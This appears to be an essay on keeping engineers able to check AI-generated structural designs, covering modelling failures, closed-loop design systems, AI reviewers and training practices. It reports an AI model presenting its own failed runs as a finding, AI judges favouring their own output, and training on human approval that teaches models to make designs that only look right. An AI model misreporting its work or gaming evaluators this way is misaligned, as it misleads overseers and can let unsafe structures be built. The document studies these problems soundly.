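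The third case comes from *Unconservative design of flat slab due to software modelling issues* (2024), a report from CROSS (Collaborative Reporting for Safer Structures), a British scheme through which engineers confidentially report safety problems. The upstairs walls of a large house didn't line up with the walls below, so a concrete slab had to carry them. The designer had modelled a wall of concrete blocks as if it were solid reinforced concrete.

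When the designer moved the slab to a second program, it treated the wall as a beam as deep as the wall was high. Bending stiffness grows with the cube of depth, so a wall ten times as deep as the slab would appear a thousand times as stiff as a strip of slab of the same width. In the model, this beam carried much of the load that the real slab would have to carry, so the program specified far too little steel reinforcement and predicted too little sag.

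CROSS reports that the finished slab had around 50% of the reinforcement it needed, while Livesey (2025), in *What we're learning from CROSS*, says it had less than half. The wall cracked, and the builders had to prop up the slab and later install a heavy steel beam.

Livesey, head of operations at CROSS, lists four missing checks. Nobody examined the modelling approach or its results, did basic hand calculations, reviewed the model independently, or had an experienced engineer look over the final drawings. CROSS's expert panel adds that a quick look at the stresses in the wall would have shown they were wrong for masonry. The designer needed results for the slab and may never have looked at the wall.

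### How often these mistakes recur

The Institution of Structural Engineers (IStructE) reviewed more than 900 CROSS reports and found that digital processes played a part in 43% of them (Lockhart, 2026, *Digital reflections*): 22% involved calculation errors, 13% errors in computer models and 8% misuse of monitoring methods. The 43% probably overstates how often engineers misused design software, since some calculation errors come from wrong assumptions that an engineer could also make on paper.

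Some mistakes recur in nearly the same form. In CROSS's *Further example of incorrect finite element modelling*, an engineer checking another building found masonry walls fully attached to the concrete slabs in the model. The engineer thought that even some experienced designers don't understand how this affects the results. CROSS advises leaving such walls out of the model in nearly all cases and entering their weight as a load.

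Livesey's *CROSS Safety Reporting Examples* shows a 1.8 m high brick retaining wall that someone had modelled as fully fixed on three sides. The design had movement joints every 4.5 m to let neighbouring lengths of wall move separately, so the sides could hardly be fixed. This is the same mistake as in the beam example, but in a real design. In another CROSS report, engineers took column forces from a finite element model and entered them in a spreadsheet meant only for evenly loaded slabs.

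Sometimes the engineer's model is right and the software is wrong. The Institution of Civil Engineers' *20 safety lessons from 20 years of CROSS-UK* (2026) describes a building control officer who noticed the same calculation error in one submission after another, caused by a flaw in the design software. CROSS's *Incorrect steel section properties in structural analysis software* (2026) describes a program whose database held wrong data for a steel section. Checking every support and load in that model would not reveal the error, so an engineer would have to compare the section's properties with a printed table or another program.

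CROSS has published more than 1,000 reports in 20 years, but they can't show how common any mistake is. Engineers choose whether to report, nobody counts the sound designs, and unnoticed faults go unreported. In *As structural engineers, safety must be our highest priority*, Lawrence (2023) believes that design errors are increasing, and cites confidential reports and legal claims. Both would also increase if people reported and sued more often, even if errors did not become more common.

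Lawrence, a director at the engineering firm Arup, gives a good reason to think many faults stay hidden. A badly designed building may stand for years before an exceptional storm or snowfall exposes the flaw, so an engineer can repeat a mistake throughout a career and still have an impressive list of finished buildings. Of the 87 problems Hanson's interviewees described, 14 were found only during or after construction.

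### AI that designs and checks in a loop

The designers in these cases at least built the models themselves. AI systems can now build the model, run the analysis and correct the design. *Verification-driven closed-loop multi-agent large language model framework for code-compliant structural design* (Luo, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system for beams, trusses and frames.

A language model turns a written request into dimensions and materials, finite element software analyses the design, and a checking program compares the results with limits from Chinese design codes. If a beam sags 21% too much, the checking program sends that figure back to the language model with an instruction to deepen the beam or use a stronger material. The language model tries again, up to ten times. A second loop adjusts designs that pass but score poorly on safety, economy, efficiency or sustainability.

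In 44 test cases, 56.8% of designs met the limits without the loops and 98.6% with them. About six of the 440 runs with the loops failed, all of them on frames, and the system marked those designs as failures. Changing the language model made no detectable difference, though that comparison covered only five cases. Luo and colleagues reasonably conclude that the outside checker accounts for most of the improvement. But the 98.6% figure comes from the same checker, so it doesn't account for faults the checker can't detect.

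The checker mainly compares sag, stress and the slenderness of struts with their limits. The team tested the finite element software on ten standard problems and got answers within 3% of the reference values. Before each analysis, the system confirms that the model has nodes and properly applied loads, and that at least one point is fixed in at least one direction.

The 8 m beam modelled with wrongly fixed ends would easily satisfy that last condition. It would then pass the limits by a wider margin than the correct model, because its calculated sag is a fifth of the real value and its calculated moment in the middle is a third. If the loop then trimmed the beam to save material, the real beam would get weaker while every check still passed.

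The system gives users a chance to catch a wrong support. It draws the structure with its supports and loads, then waits for the user to confirm the drawing. In the main tests, however, a script supplied the default answers, so the results don't show how often a person would notice the error.

The loops also reduced the material used by 5.8%, and the average of the designs' lowest safety factors fell from about 10.4 to 6.7, which is still a generous margin for these simple structures. But surplus material can keep a building from failing if the error in the designer's model is small enough, so an accurate model matters more when software removes that material.

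Yu and colleagues' floating wind foundation came from a similar loop. Software worked out where the structure needed steel, and another program adjusted the size of each part using simulations of wind and waves. The scoring program gave the design 91 based on its power capacity, steel use, cost, ease of construction and fatigue life. Only fatigue life directly concerns whether the foundation will break, so most of the evidence on strength and stability comes from the simulations.

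Yu and colleagues compared the program's scores with scores based on classification society rules and found a rank correlation of 0.717. They used the same 11 floating wind projects that they had used to set the program's scale, so the result is weak evidence of how well the program would score other designs.

Software can shape small mechanical parts by the same general method, known as topology optimisation. It starts with all the space the part may occupy, calculates how the loads travel through it, removes material that carries little load, and repeats. If an engineer forgets to enter a sideways load on a bracket, the software may remove the rib that would have resisted it. A person who overlooked the same load might have drawn a heavier, plainer bracket that happened to withstand it.

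| Design system | What its checks cover | What they take for granted |
|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues: beams, trusses and frames | Sag, stress and slenderness against code limits | Supports, spans and loads, once the user has confirmed the drawing |
| Yu and colleagues: floating wind foundation | Strength, stability, motion and fatigue in simulations, plus a score that includes cost | Sea conditions, load cases and the simulation models |
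| Commercial software: bracket for NASA's balloon telescope | Mass, stress and lowest vibration frequency | Bolt positions, shock load and material data |

An engineer can still balance the forces on an optimised part. If a bracket holds a 5 kg instrument and has to survive ten times gravity, the bolts must together resist about 490 N. If the software reports 49 N, someone has left out the factor of ten. This check finds missing loads and mixed-up units. It won't show that the model holds a bolt too rigidly, for the same reason that the upward forces on the beam didn't reveal its fixed ends.

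### Checking a language model's calculations

Engineers also ask chatbots for single calculations. STRUCTURE magazine's *AI vs Hand Calculations* reports a test that gave GPT-5, an OpenAI model since replaced by newer ones, three attempts at each of five structures. The internal forces in these structures depend on how stiff the parts are as well as on the balance of loads.

GPT-5 read the lengths, loads and supports correctly from simple drawings, chose a textbook method and wrote a program to apply it. But it often got the answer wrong, sometimes on a problem it had solved correctly in another attempt. Whenever its answer differed from the hand calculation, the engineers repeated the calculation by a second method to make sure the mistake wasn't theirs.

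AI has become far better at mathematics since then, so the test is weak evidence of how often current models fail. Comparing three attempts is still a useful way to find errors. If they disagree, at least one is wrong and the engineer knows to investigate, but attempts that agree may all contain the same mistake.

IStructE's *Calculation models* gives the most specific advice. Its main principle is to treat a language model's output like a graduate's work, except that the model is overconfident and unlikely to ask for help. The designer should ask for one step at a time, such as the bending strength of a beam, and have the model state the clause, the equation number and the meaning of every symbol. Engineers should then check that the equation is in the design code, because language models sometimes invent equations. For questions about how a structure behaves, they should ask for references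 and test the answer with a simplified calculation.

IStructE also advises having a person work through the calculations, but this part of its advice is outdated. It relies partly on GPT-4's answer in June 2025 about its own reliability. Current systems, such as Luo and colleagues', can pass the arithmetic to ordinary engineering software, which is more accurate than a tired engineer using a calculator.

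A checker can catch an invented formula by looking it up, but not a real formula used in the wrong place. Both wL²/8 and wL²/24 are in the textbooks. To choose between them, the checker has to look at the drawing of the connection and know whether its bolts would stop the end of the beam from rotating.

Comparing a language model to a graduate engineer also has limits. An experienced engineer learns which mistakes a particular graduate tends to make, but the mistakes a language model tends to make may change with the next version. A checker can review a graduate's calculation only if the checker knows how to do it. IStructE says checkers should be familiar with the process, which most of today's checkers learned by doing such calculations themselves.

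IStructE strongly discourages engineers from using a language model as the independent checker. It wants a competent chartered engineer to check the work and accept responsibility for it. For British highway structures in the two most demanding categories, the designers should record which language model they used, and the independent checkers should avoid that model and any tool built on it. This is difficult because many companies' in-house tools are built on the same few commercial models. Two different models may also repeat the same error if it appeared in textbooks they were both trained on, just as two AI-written compilers may share a fault.

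Rough calculations are central to this advice, but students may not be learning them. *To Teach, To Leverage or To Exclude* (Solnosky, 2026) surveyed 16 US academics and 35 practising structural engineers. In about 60% of their answers, the academics said their programmes did not teach approximate methods of analysis, though the engineers often used these methods to get quick reference answers. The engineers also wanted universities to spend more time on ways to validate software results. The survey was small, and most of the engineers had graduated from one university, so the percentages are only a rough guide.

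### How well engineers spot a faulty model

Savoie and Frey's catapult experiment is still the clearest measurement of how well engineers notice a mistake in a model. Only 15 of the 54 engineers identified the swapped masses, though their median experience was 12 years. They had to predict each result before seeing it, so that they wouldn't follow the procedure mindlessly. Engineers may not make such predictions in ordinary work, and could do worse.

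Two trained observers watched videos of the engineers and judged whether each result surprised them.

| How the engineers varied the settings | Surprised when the mistake affected the comparison | Surprised when it didn't |
|---|---|---|
| One at a time | 22 of 26 (85%) | 52 of 131 (40%) |
| Several at once | 22 of 46 (48%) | 43 of 102 (42%) |

Among engineers who changed one setting at a time, surprise was a fairly good sign of the mistake. Those who changed several at once were about equally surprised by right and wrong results, so their surprise was almost no help in spotting it. Even in the first group, more engineers looked surprised at the faulty result than named its cause. The Boeing 747 pilots likewise noticed faulty instruments more often than they diagnosed them.

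Savoie and Frey advise engineers to start from a case they understand and change one thing at a time until they can predict the effect. An engineer could do this with an AI's finished model, but she has to choose a change that would reveal the fault. Halving the span of the 8 m beam doesn't reveal it, because the moment in the middle falls to a quarter whether the ends are fixed or free to rotate. Freeing the ends does, because the moment triples in the faulty model but stays the same in a correct one.

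The experiment used one mistake at one organisation, and the participants were trying to improve a design, not check one. Only 56 of the about 750 people invited volunteered, so they may have been unusually interested in such problems.

Most measurements of checking in structural engineering are from the 1980s. In *Checking Models in Structural Design*, Stewart and Melchers (1989) used students' exam answers to study how well people check their own work, and surveys of practising engineers to study detailed independent checks and quicker overview checks. They found that fairly simple formulas could describe parts of the checking process. Wind-load calculations like those in *Human error in structural reliability IV* are easier to follow line by line than a finite element model with thousands of nodes.

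The simulations in *Error control in member design* suggest that checks improve safety most when each catches between 60% and 90% of errors. Two independent checks would together miss 16% of errors if each caught 60%, but 52% if each caught only 28%, the share of engineers who found the catapult mistake. Researchers don't seem to have tested engineers, or even students, on AI-generated structural designs with deliberately inserted faults, so nobody knows what share of errors they would catch.

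## Is human checking skill worth its cost as AI improves?

An engineer might spend one day a week designing beams without AI so that she can still judge the beams an AI designs. Her employer gets less in return for that day as AI improves, because she has fewer faulty designs to catch.

AI is also improving quickly at work close to engineering. The Remote Labor Index compares AI with paid professionals on real freelance projects, including computer-aided design and architecture. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the share of projects on which the best AI matched or beat the professional rose from 2.5% at the index's release to 15.8% with Anthropic's Fable 5. Newer models have since replaced Fable 5.

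### Moving up a level

Optimists expect engineers to lose some skills and gain more valuable ones, as happened with earlier tools. Most programmers can't read machine instructions, but they write far larger programs than the people who once had to. Calculators are the most closely studied example. Margondai and colleagues cite meta-analyses of 79 and 54 classroom studies, which found that calculators improved pupils' mathematical skills. If AI has the same effect, an engineer who no longer sizes beams will have more time to ask whether the specification is right.

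But a calculator does one narrow job and is almost never wrong, and the engineer still chooses the formula. An AI that generates designs chooses the formula too. Margondai and colleagues similarly distinguish tools that store and calculate from AI that also composes the work, though they call their argument a hypothesis with limited evidence.

Compilers are a better comparison because they do make mistakes. Most programmers could stop reading machine code partly because specialists kept testing compilers and millions of users ran into the remaining faults. Some people therefore still had to understand machine code. A bracket that an AI designs for one telescope won't have millions of users to expose its faults.

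Even a reliable tool can weaken a skill. Margondai and colleagues cite research in which habitual users of satellite navigation had worse spatial memory and a steeper decline over three years. That loss seldom matters to drivers, because few need to check the route, but a similar loss would matter to an engineer whose job is to check designs before approving them.

The higher-level work may not stay with people for long either. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested AI models on tasks from their own work at the research group Epoch AI. The models did better at clearly defined tasks, such as coding, than at tasks that need judgement, which supports the optimists. But Epoch had already dropped one task, making basic charts, because AI usually produced an acceptable one at the first attempt. If AI keeps taking over the next level of work, engineers may not have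 time to become experts at it.

### Letting AI check AI

An AI reviewer can read every design without losing concentration, and it may also judge designs better than a person would. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) describes results for an AI critic called CriticGPT, which outperformed individual people at evaluating AI output. People working with CriticGPT did no better than CriticGPT alone. If the same were true of structural designs, an employer would gain nothing by paying an engineer to check the AI's review.

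An AI reviewer may share the blind spots of the AI that produced the design. In November, Epoch AI published results for six recent models on real work tasks. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the standard Epoch AI expects of employees, and that the models preferred their own output to better human work. The tasks came from a research organisation rather than an engineering firm, but an AI reviewer with the same preference could pass an AI's weak bracket and reject a person's sound one.

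Other studies disagree about how common this self-preference is. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight AI judges ranked answers to medical questions, and each ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did. Showing the judges which model had written each answer reduced the bias by about 8%, so hiding the names offers little protection. The judges also favoured answers from other models in their own family about as much as their own. But *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) found that only eight of 20 models favoured their own work, while nine marked it down and three showed no clear bias.

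A model may also choose its own wrong answer simply because the question is too hard for it. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) corrects for this by comparing the model with others of similar ability. On a set of maths problems, the correction removed nearly 99% of the apparent self-preference on average. On a broader multiple-choice test, seven of 11 models still showed a significant bias.

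An AI reviewer can miss a fault because it favours its own style or because it can't solve the problem. An employer can address the first by using another company's model, but another model of similar ability may be no better at solving the problem.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how much different models' mistakes overlap. On one set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions, when two models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time on average. Random choices among the three wrong answers would match 33% of the time. On a second set, with more options per question, the models' wrong answers matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choices.

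Using models from two companies helped surprisingly little. On the first set, when two models were both wrong, pairs from the same company gave the same wrong answer about two percentage points more often than otherwise similar pairs from different companies. Accuracy mattered more, as the rate was about 13 points higher when both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average.

Some of that overlap may come from mistakes in the test. Margondai and colleagues cite an estimate that 6.5% of the questions in the collection behind both sets have errors in their official answers. For a model that scores 85%, these questions could account for up to two-fifths of its apparent errors, and accurate models would be marked wrong for giving the same answers. The test also asks models to choose among given answers, which is different from checking a design and deciding whether a support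 can rotate.

Still, different AI models' errors also overlap on other kinds of task. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of models from three companies had an average correlation of 0.77 over 568 questions. The correlation among human forecasters is typically 0.1 to 0.3, but that range comes from earlier research, so the comparison is rough. Events that surprise everyone also make all forecasters' errors look alike.

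A small blind spot shared by the AI designer and an AI reviewer can make a large difference to the value of a human check. In the earlier example, five faulty designs reached the engineer. Suppose the AI reviewer catches 90% of faults outside the shared blind spot and none inside it, while an engineer catches 60% of each kind.

| Reviewers | Faulty designs let through, no shared blind spot | With 40% of faults in a shared blind spot |
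|---|---|---|
| One AI | 0.5 | 2.3 |
| Two AIs with the same blind spot | 0.05 | 2.0 |
| One AI and the engineer | 0.2 | 0.9 |

If the two AIs share no blind spot, the second AI is the better choice and probably the cheaper one. But the engineer is more useful once about 5% of the faults are in a shared blind spot. If her catch rate had fallen to 20%, she would be more useful only once about 26% of the faults were there. The case for a human checker therefore depends on her skill as well as the AIs' weaknesses. It also assumes that she doesn't have the same blind spot, which she might if she learned from the textbooks the AIs were trained on.

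Nobody seems to have measured this overlap for engineering designs. A firm could measure it by giving several AI reviewers designs that contain real faults made by other AIs, then counting the faults that every reviewer misses.

### Keeping skill as insurance

Engineering skill may be worth keeping as insurance even if the AI seldom fails, because it takes years to build and a firm can't acquire it after something goes wrong. The engineers who redesigned the Sleipner platform by hand already had the skill when they needed it.

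Even a skilled engineer may approve a bad design because the last thousand were sound. *Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) cites a model by Bastani and Cachon in which more reliable AI makes it prohibitively expensive to keep people vigilant, so a firm may even prefer less reliable AI.

Singh and colleagues built an economic model of how much practice a firm should pay for. It covers two periods and a worker who performs worse than the AI.

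| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| s | The worker's skill: the share of a standard workload he completes correctly without AI |
| α | The AI's capability: the share it completes correctly when it works |
| π | The chance that the AI fails and the worker has to take over |
| h | How far the firm involves the worker in the AI's work, from 0 to 1 |
| δ | How strongly his involvement affects the result when the AI works |
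| φ and γ | How fast he learns when involved, and how fast he loses skill when not |

The share of the workload that gets done correctly is, on average,

output = (1 − π)[α − δh(α − s)] + πs.

The first part is the output when the AI works. It falls as h rises, because the worker is less good than the AI and his involvement drags the result toward his own level. The second part is what he achieves alone when the AI fails. His skill in the next period is

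s₂ = s₁ + (1 − π)[h(φπ + γ) − γ](α − s₁).

The worker's skill stays level when h = γ/(φπ + γ), where h is his level of involvement and π is the AI's failure rate. In one of the paper's examples, with φ at 0.5 and γ at 0.3, the firm has to involve him at a level of 0.57 to preserve his skill if the AI fails 45% of the time. If the AI fails only 5% of the time, the level rises to 0.92 because he gets less practice from taking over, which is the irony Bainbridge described.

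To decide whether practice pays, the firm compares the output it loses today with the output it gains later. Involving a weak worker costs more output than involving a strong one, but he also learns more, and the two effects cancel out. The firm should pay for more practice as long as

β(π₂ − w) > δ/(φπ₁ + γ),

where π₁ and π₂ are the AI's failure rates now and in the next period, β discounts future income, and w is the extra pay that a more skilled worker commands, as a share of the revenue from a full workload.

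The worker's skill matters in the second period only when the AI fails, so this condition depends heavily on the AI's future reliability but not on its future capability (how well it performs when it doesn't fail). With the example's other values (δ = 0.05, β = 0.95 and π₁ = 0.45), practice can't be worthwhile unless the AI will fail more than 10% of the time, even if skill adds nothing to wages.

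Once wages are included, a firm that expects a future failure rate of 35% should pay for enough practice to bring its lowest-skilled workers up to a skill of about 0.25. At 30%, it should pay for no practice. The lowest-skilled workers are the first to get practice and the last to lose it, because they are the cheapest to bring up to a useful level.

Singh and colleagues chose these numbers to illustrate their model rather than deriving them from data on engineers. Taken literally, the numbers would mean that almost every engineering firm should stop paying for practice, since faulty designs are far rarer than one in ten. Singh and colleagues also mainly had in mind a worker who takes over from a failed AI, and a checker differs from that worker in ways that make the checker's skill more valuable.

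In the model, a failure costs only the revenue from work not completed correctly, but an engineering failure can cost much more. The sinking of the Sleipner A platform cost about $700 million. The model also treats involving a less skilled person as harmful whenever the AI works, but a checker who couldn't have produced a design may still find a fault in it.

For a checker, it is simpler and more suitable to compare the cost of practice with the cost of the faults it stops. In the earlier example, an engineer who catches 60% of faults instead of 20% stops two more faulty designs in every 1,000, or 0.4 more with the better AI. If the practice that maintains her skill costs $20,000 per 1,000 designs, it is worth the money when a missed fault costs more than $10,000 with the first AI, or more than $50,000 with the better one. The practice is clearly worth it for a chip that would cost millions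 to manufacture again. For a bracket that will break harmlessly on a test bench, it may already cost more than it saves.

The cost of practice also depends on the number of engineers, not the number of designs. If AI lets each engineer approve ten times as many designs without checking them less thoroughly, the same practice costs a tenth as much per design.

Either calculation requires the firm to know how often the AI is wrong, and it learns that partly from its checkers. Suppose five of 955 designs are faulty. An engineer who catches three reports a failure rate of about 0.3%, while one who catches one reports about 0.1%. The firm with the weaker engineer will think its AI fails a third as often, and may cut her practice further. Singh and colleagues' model omits this problem because the firm in it knows the AI's failure rate in advance. A firm could correct its estimate by using seeded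 faults to measure what share each engineer misses.

### When engineers can leave

The calculations so far assume that the engineer stays with the firm. Singh and colleagues then add a second, identical firm that pays the same wages, and let workers choose between the two each period. Workers base their choice on how much skill each job builds and on personal preferences, such as where they want to work.

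If workers choose between the two firms almost entirely by personal preference, half of them end up at each firm in the second period, no matter who trained them. A firm that pays for practice then gets only half of the benefit. In the example, the AI would have to fail more than 20% of the time, instead of 10%, before the firm could recover the cost of practice. This result is consistent with the economist Gary Becker's 1962 argument that employers have little reason to pay for skills that workers can take elsewhere.

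The result can reverse if workers choose jobs mainly for the skills they build. Practice then helps a firm recruit, and Singh and colleagues show that the firm may offer it mostly to people just below the AI's level, because involving them reduces output only slightly and extra skill raises their future pay the most. In this case, firms offer more practice when the AI is more capable, because workers have more to learn from it. A more reliable AI can lead firms to offer either more or less practice.

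A firm whose workers can't leave trains its weakest people first, but a firm competing for talent may train them last. Graduates would then be more likely never to learn how to check designs ("never-skilling").

Identical firms can also end up behaving differently. In one of the paper's examples, one firm involves its workers fully and the other doesn't involve them at all. The second firm earns more per worker (7.73 against 7.47, in the model's units) because it later hires people the first firm has trained. If many engineering firms reason this way, each may count on the others to train good checkers.

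It is unclear how engineers would respond. Surveys that Singh and colleagues cite suggest that workers in general care about learning and advancement, but employers rarely state in job advertisements how often they switch off the AI. Knowledge of one company's products is also harder to use elsewhere, so a firm has more reason to pay for engineers to learn its products than to practise general skills such as structural analysis.

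### Teaching AI to look right

Human judgement affects the AI as well as the released designs. In a common training method, people compare a model's outputs, and developers train the model to produce more of the kind people prefer. *Human-AI Complementarity* warns that once AI exceeds people's ability to evaluate it, this method can reward work that only looks good.

Suppose evaluators compare two designs for the 8 m beam. One has the correct simple supports and needs a heavy steel section. The other wrongly fixes the ends, which makes a much lighter section look strong enough. Both have tidy reports and pass every limit. An evaluator who doesn't look at the supports will probably prefer the lighter beam, and after thousands of such choices the model will fix the ends more often.

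An evaluator can do this harm even if she catches most faults. Suppose she approves 75% of sound designs and 30% of faulty ones overall, but 90% of those with wrongly fixed ends. An AI trained on her approval earns the most approval by wrongly fixing the ends every time, so it learns to make that fault more often. In ordinary checking, missing a fault lets it through but doesn't make the AI produce it more often.

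Wen and colleagues demonstrated the problem in 2024 with models that are long out of date. Training a model on human approval made its answers more convincing to people but no more often correct, and people accepted more of its wrong answers.

Recent models can still produce errors that an evaluator might reward. In the October tests by Hong and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other AI models but set the limit on the length of their text too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A hurried evaluator could have rewarded this as an interesting result. The tests don't show that training on approval caused the mistake, but rewarding it would encourage more mistakes like it.

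Developers can avoid some of this by rewarding designs that pass a simulation or a proof instead of designs people like. But the faulty beam would still pass a simulation that models its supports incorrectly.

Another approach is to help human evaluators with AI. Some developers use AI critics, and others have AI systems argue against each other in front of a human judge. *Human-AI Complementarity* calls the results promising but mixed. Besides the CriticGPT result, it cites experiments in which debate helped only when the debaters knew something the judge did not. An engineer who already has the drawings, loads and model may therefore gain little from watching two AIs argue about them.

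Singh and colleagues cite a meta-analysis which found that in other work, too, teams of people and AI often did worse than the better of the two alone, especially when the AI was the stronger partner. Margondai and colleagues point out that most of its 106 experiments predate the best language models, so today's teams may do better or worse.

Expert judgement can still improve an AI reviewer. In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, Evans (2026) reports on 6,749 scientists who rated research ideas that AI had derived from their papers. Existing AI judges agreed only weakly with the scientists. A fairly small model trained on the scientists' ratings did up to 27% better than the leading models. Judging research ideas involves taste in a way that checking a beam's supports does not, but the same method could help an AI learn what experienced engineers look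 for.

A few hundred engineers could provide such ratings for a model that designs millions of parts. Their skill would therefore be worth paying for long after it stopped making sense for everyone who approves a bracket to keep practicing. But AI developers would get much of the benefit, while engineering firms would bear the cost of giving graduates the years of design work they need to become such experts.

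## Which practices keep checking skill alive?

Paying engineers to practise makes sense only if the practice works, and few of the common proposals have faced a test with engineers.

| Practice | Status | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Regular work with AI switched off | Tested elsewhere (pilots and doctors, without random assignment) | Working days |
| AI only after a number of unaided cases | Only proposed | Slower beginners |
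| Judging before seeing the AI's answer | Tested elsewhere (decisions made with AI advice) | Minutes per design |
| Asking AI for explanations, not answers | Tested on programmers and elsewhere, for learning but not for checking | Slower work |
| Feedback on how people use AI | Tested elsewhere (adults doing fractions) | Software |
| Diagnosing flawed designs | Tested elsewhere (trainees in process plants) | Preparing the faults |
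| Explaining a design aloud | Only proposed; one engineering course uses it but hasn't measured its effect | Senior engineers' time |
| Seeded faults in ordinary work | Used on engineers to measure checking; tested elsewhere as practice | Preparation and safeguards |

### Working without AI

In letters responding to Budzyń and colleagues, two groups of doctors recommend regular sessions with the AI switched off. One group, van de Sande and colleagues, also wants hospitals to track performance with and without AI separately, so that good results with AI can't hide a decline in unassisted performance. Hümmer and colleagues suggest alternating assisted and unassisted problems, with feedback, and making the unassisted ones harder over time.

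An engineer can practice checking on a job that the AI has already designed. She sizes the main parts from the specification without looking at the AI's answer, then explains every difference between her sizes and the AI's. The AI's design still goes through its normal checks, so the exercise takes up her time but doesn't delay the project.

The evidence for unaided practice is mixed. Pilots with more recent hand-flying flew more steadily, but they partly chose how often to fly by hand. Among doctors who alternated between working with and without AI, detection rates held up in Japan and fell in Poland.

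*Artificial Intelligence-Induced Deskilling in Interventional Pulmonology* (Marchi and Corbetta, 2026) reports a survey of 118 lung specialists in ten countries. Most (84%) wanted training sessions without AI, and 70% supported formal rules such as a minimum number of procedures without it. These are opinions from a field that has only begun to use AI. The paper also cites as a precedent a supposed FAA requirement for minimum hours of manual flying, but the FAA has advised airlines against quotas that lack scientific support.

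Under a stricter proposal, beginners would handle a set number of cases alone before using AI. In colonoscopy, 300 cases might be reasonable, since trainees' detection rates levelled off at about that point in one study. A number is harder to choose for structural engineers, because they may learn less from 300 similar beams than from 30 varied structures. A firm could instead give juniors the AI once they pass a test of unaided checking. Either way, juniors would produce less in the meantime and start learning to work with AI later.

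### Judging first

In *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI*, Wu (2026) recommends that trainees interpret an image before they see the AI's assessment, then compare the two. An engineer could similarly write down the largest bending moment, the sag and the likely weak point before opening the AI's report. If she has estimated a bending moment of 160 kNm for the 8 m beam, the AI's 53 kNm will be hard to overlook.

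This takes a few minutes, and the notes record how good her estimates are. *Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which prompts to reason independently helped people evaluate AI advice more critically. That supports judging first as a defence against automation bias, but it doesn't show that people keep more skill over the years.

Predictions may also fail to expose a fault. Savoie and Frey's engineers predicted every result, and most still missed the mistake in the simulation. A prediction helps only if the fault changes the predicted quantity, so an engineer needs to choose quantities that depend on the riskiest assumptions. For the beam, predicting the upward forces at the supports would not expose the fault.

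### Assistants that limit reliance

Programmers who asked AI for explanations learned more than those who had it write the code, but they had chosen for themselves how to use it. A company could make that choice for its engineers by setting up an assistant that gives hints instead of answers. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all have learning modes that work roughly like this. Maier and colleagues warn that weaker learners may lose motivation and depend on the system more, and that people can get round the restriction. An engineer on a deadline has good reason to do so by switching to another chatbot.

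Small obstacles to getting AI help may be enough to keep checking skill alive. In the puzzle experiment in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, people asked for more help when asking was easier. The paper suggests designing assistants to encourage a first attempt, delay their help or give partial hints.

Maier and colleagues tested two ways to discourage reliance on AI without withholding anything. In August 2026, 704 adults in Britain practised ten fraction problems and then solved six more without AI. During practice, most had an AI assistant that gave guidance by default and a full answer only on request.

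After each practice problem, some participants received metacognitive feedback, which helps people monitor their own thinking. It described how they had used the assistant, what that meant for their practice, and what to notice about their understanding. Others earned points based on how much help they had requested. A correct answer earned 10 points with no help or only guidance, 5 after a request for an intermediate result, and 1 after a request for the full answer.

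| Group | People | Practice problems on which they requested the answer | Correct on the test without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 146 | – | 65% |
| AI only | 137 | 18% | 62% |
| AI and feedback | 144 | 13% | 67% |
| AI and points | 138 | 15% | 58% |
| AI, feedback and points | 139 | 10% | 64% |

Among people with AI, those who received feedback scored five or six percentage points higher on average than those who didn't, or about a third of a question. The result passed the planned one-sided test (p = 0.03), but the 95% interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.98 to 2.33, so there may be no effect. People who had both AI and feedback did about as well as people who never had AI. The AI-only group scored lower than the group without AI, so feedback may have prevented a loss, but that gap was small enough to be chance.

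The points had a less useful effect. People used the assistant less, but when they did use it, they still requested the full answer 63% of the time, compared with 51% for those who got only feedback. An employer who rewards engineers just for using less AI might get the same result. The employer could instead give feedback, such as telling an engineer that she asked for the beam size before estimating it on four of her last five jobs. Nobody has tested this, and a test taken straight after ten fraction problems is weak evidence of what would happen over a career.

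*Agents That Teach* (Mehra, Suri and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype that questions programmers about their AI agent's work. The agent records what it changed, why, which alternatives it considered and how confident it was. The system then picks an idea the programmer may not know and queues a question about it. A poor answer leads to a short lesson and a second question.

Mehra and colleagues have not yet tested whether anyone learns from their system. Programmers answer its questions when they like, which avoids interruptions but makes the questions easy to ignore. The lessons also depend on the agent's account of its reasons. If an agent wrongly explained why a beam's ends were fixed, the system might teach the engineer the same mistake.

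### Flawed designs and spoken explanations

Wu also wants trainees to discuss cases that the AI got wrong. An engineering version would give a trainee a faulty design and ask her to find the fault, trace its cause and work out what would happen if someone built it. Going by Duncan's work in process plants, this may prepare people better for familiar faults than for new ones.

The CROSS reports are a ready source of real mistakes, and an AI could easily invent many more. But an AI that doesn't recognise a fault is unlikely to plant it. The collection should therefore include faults that AI reviewers have missed in real designs.

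*When AI Can Build It, What Should We Assess?* describes an engineering course in which 87 students, in 17 teams, could give large parts of their projects to AI. They had to explain their progress and decisions aloud at weekly meetings, where teachers could ask individual students follow-up questions. A supervised written exam without AI counted for 30% of the marks, and students needed at least 30% on it to pass the course.

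The paper describes how the course ran but doesn't report whether the students became better at checking. It warns that oral answers depend on how much time is available and who asks the questions, and that software can collect evidence about students faster than teachers can interpret it.

Two people on a design team could do the same in an hour. One should ask the other questions that a rehearsed explanation doesn't cover, such as what happens to the moment in the middle of the beam if the ends can rotate. Someone who has only read the AI's report may struggle to answer.

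### False weapons in real luggage

Airport security seeds faults on a large scale. A system called threat image projection adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag. Airports do this to between 1% and 4% of bags, according to Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*.

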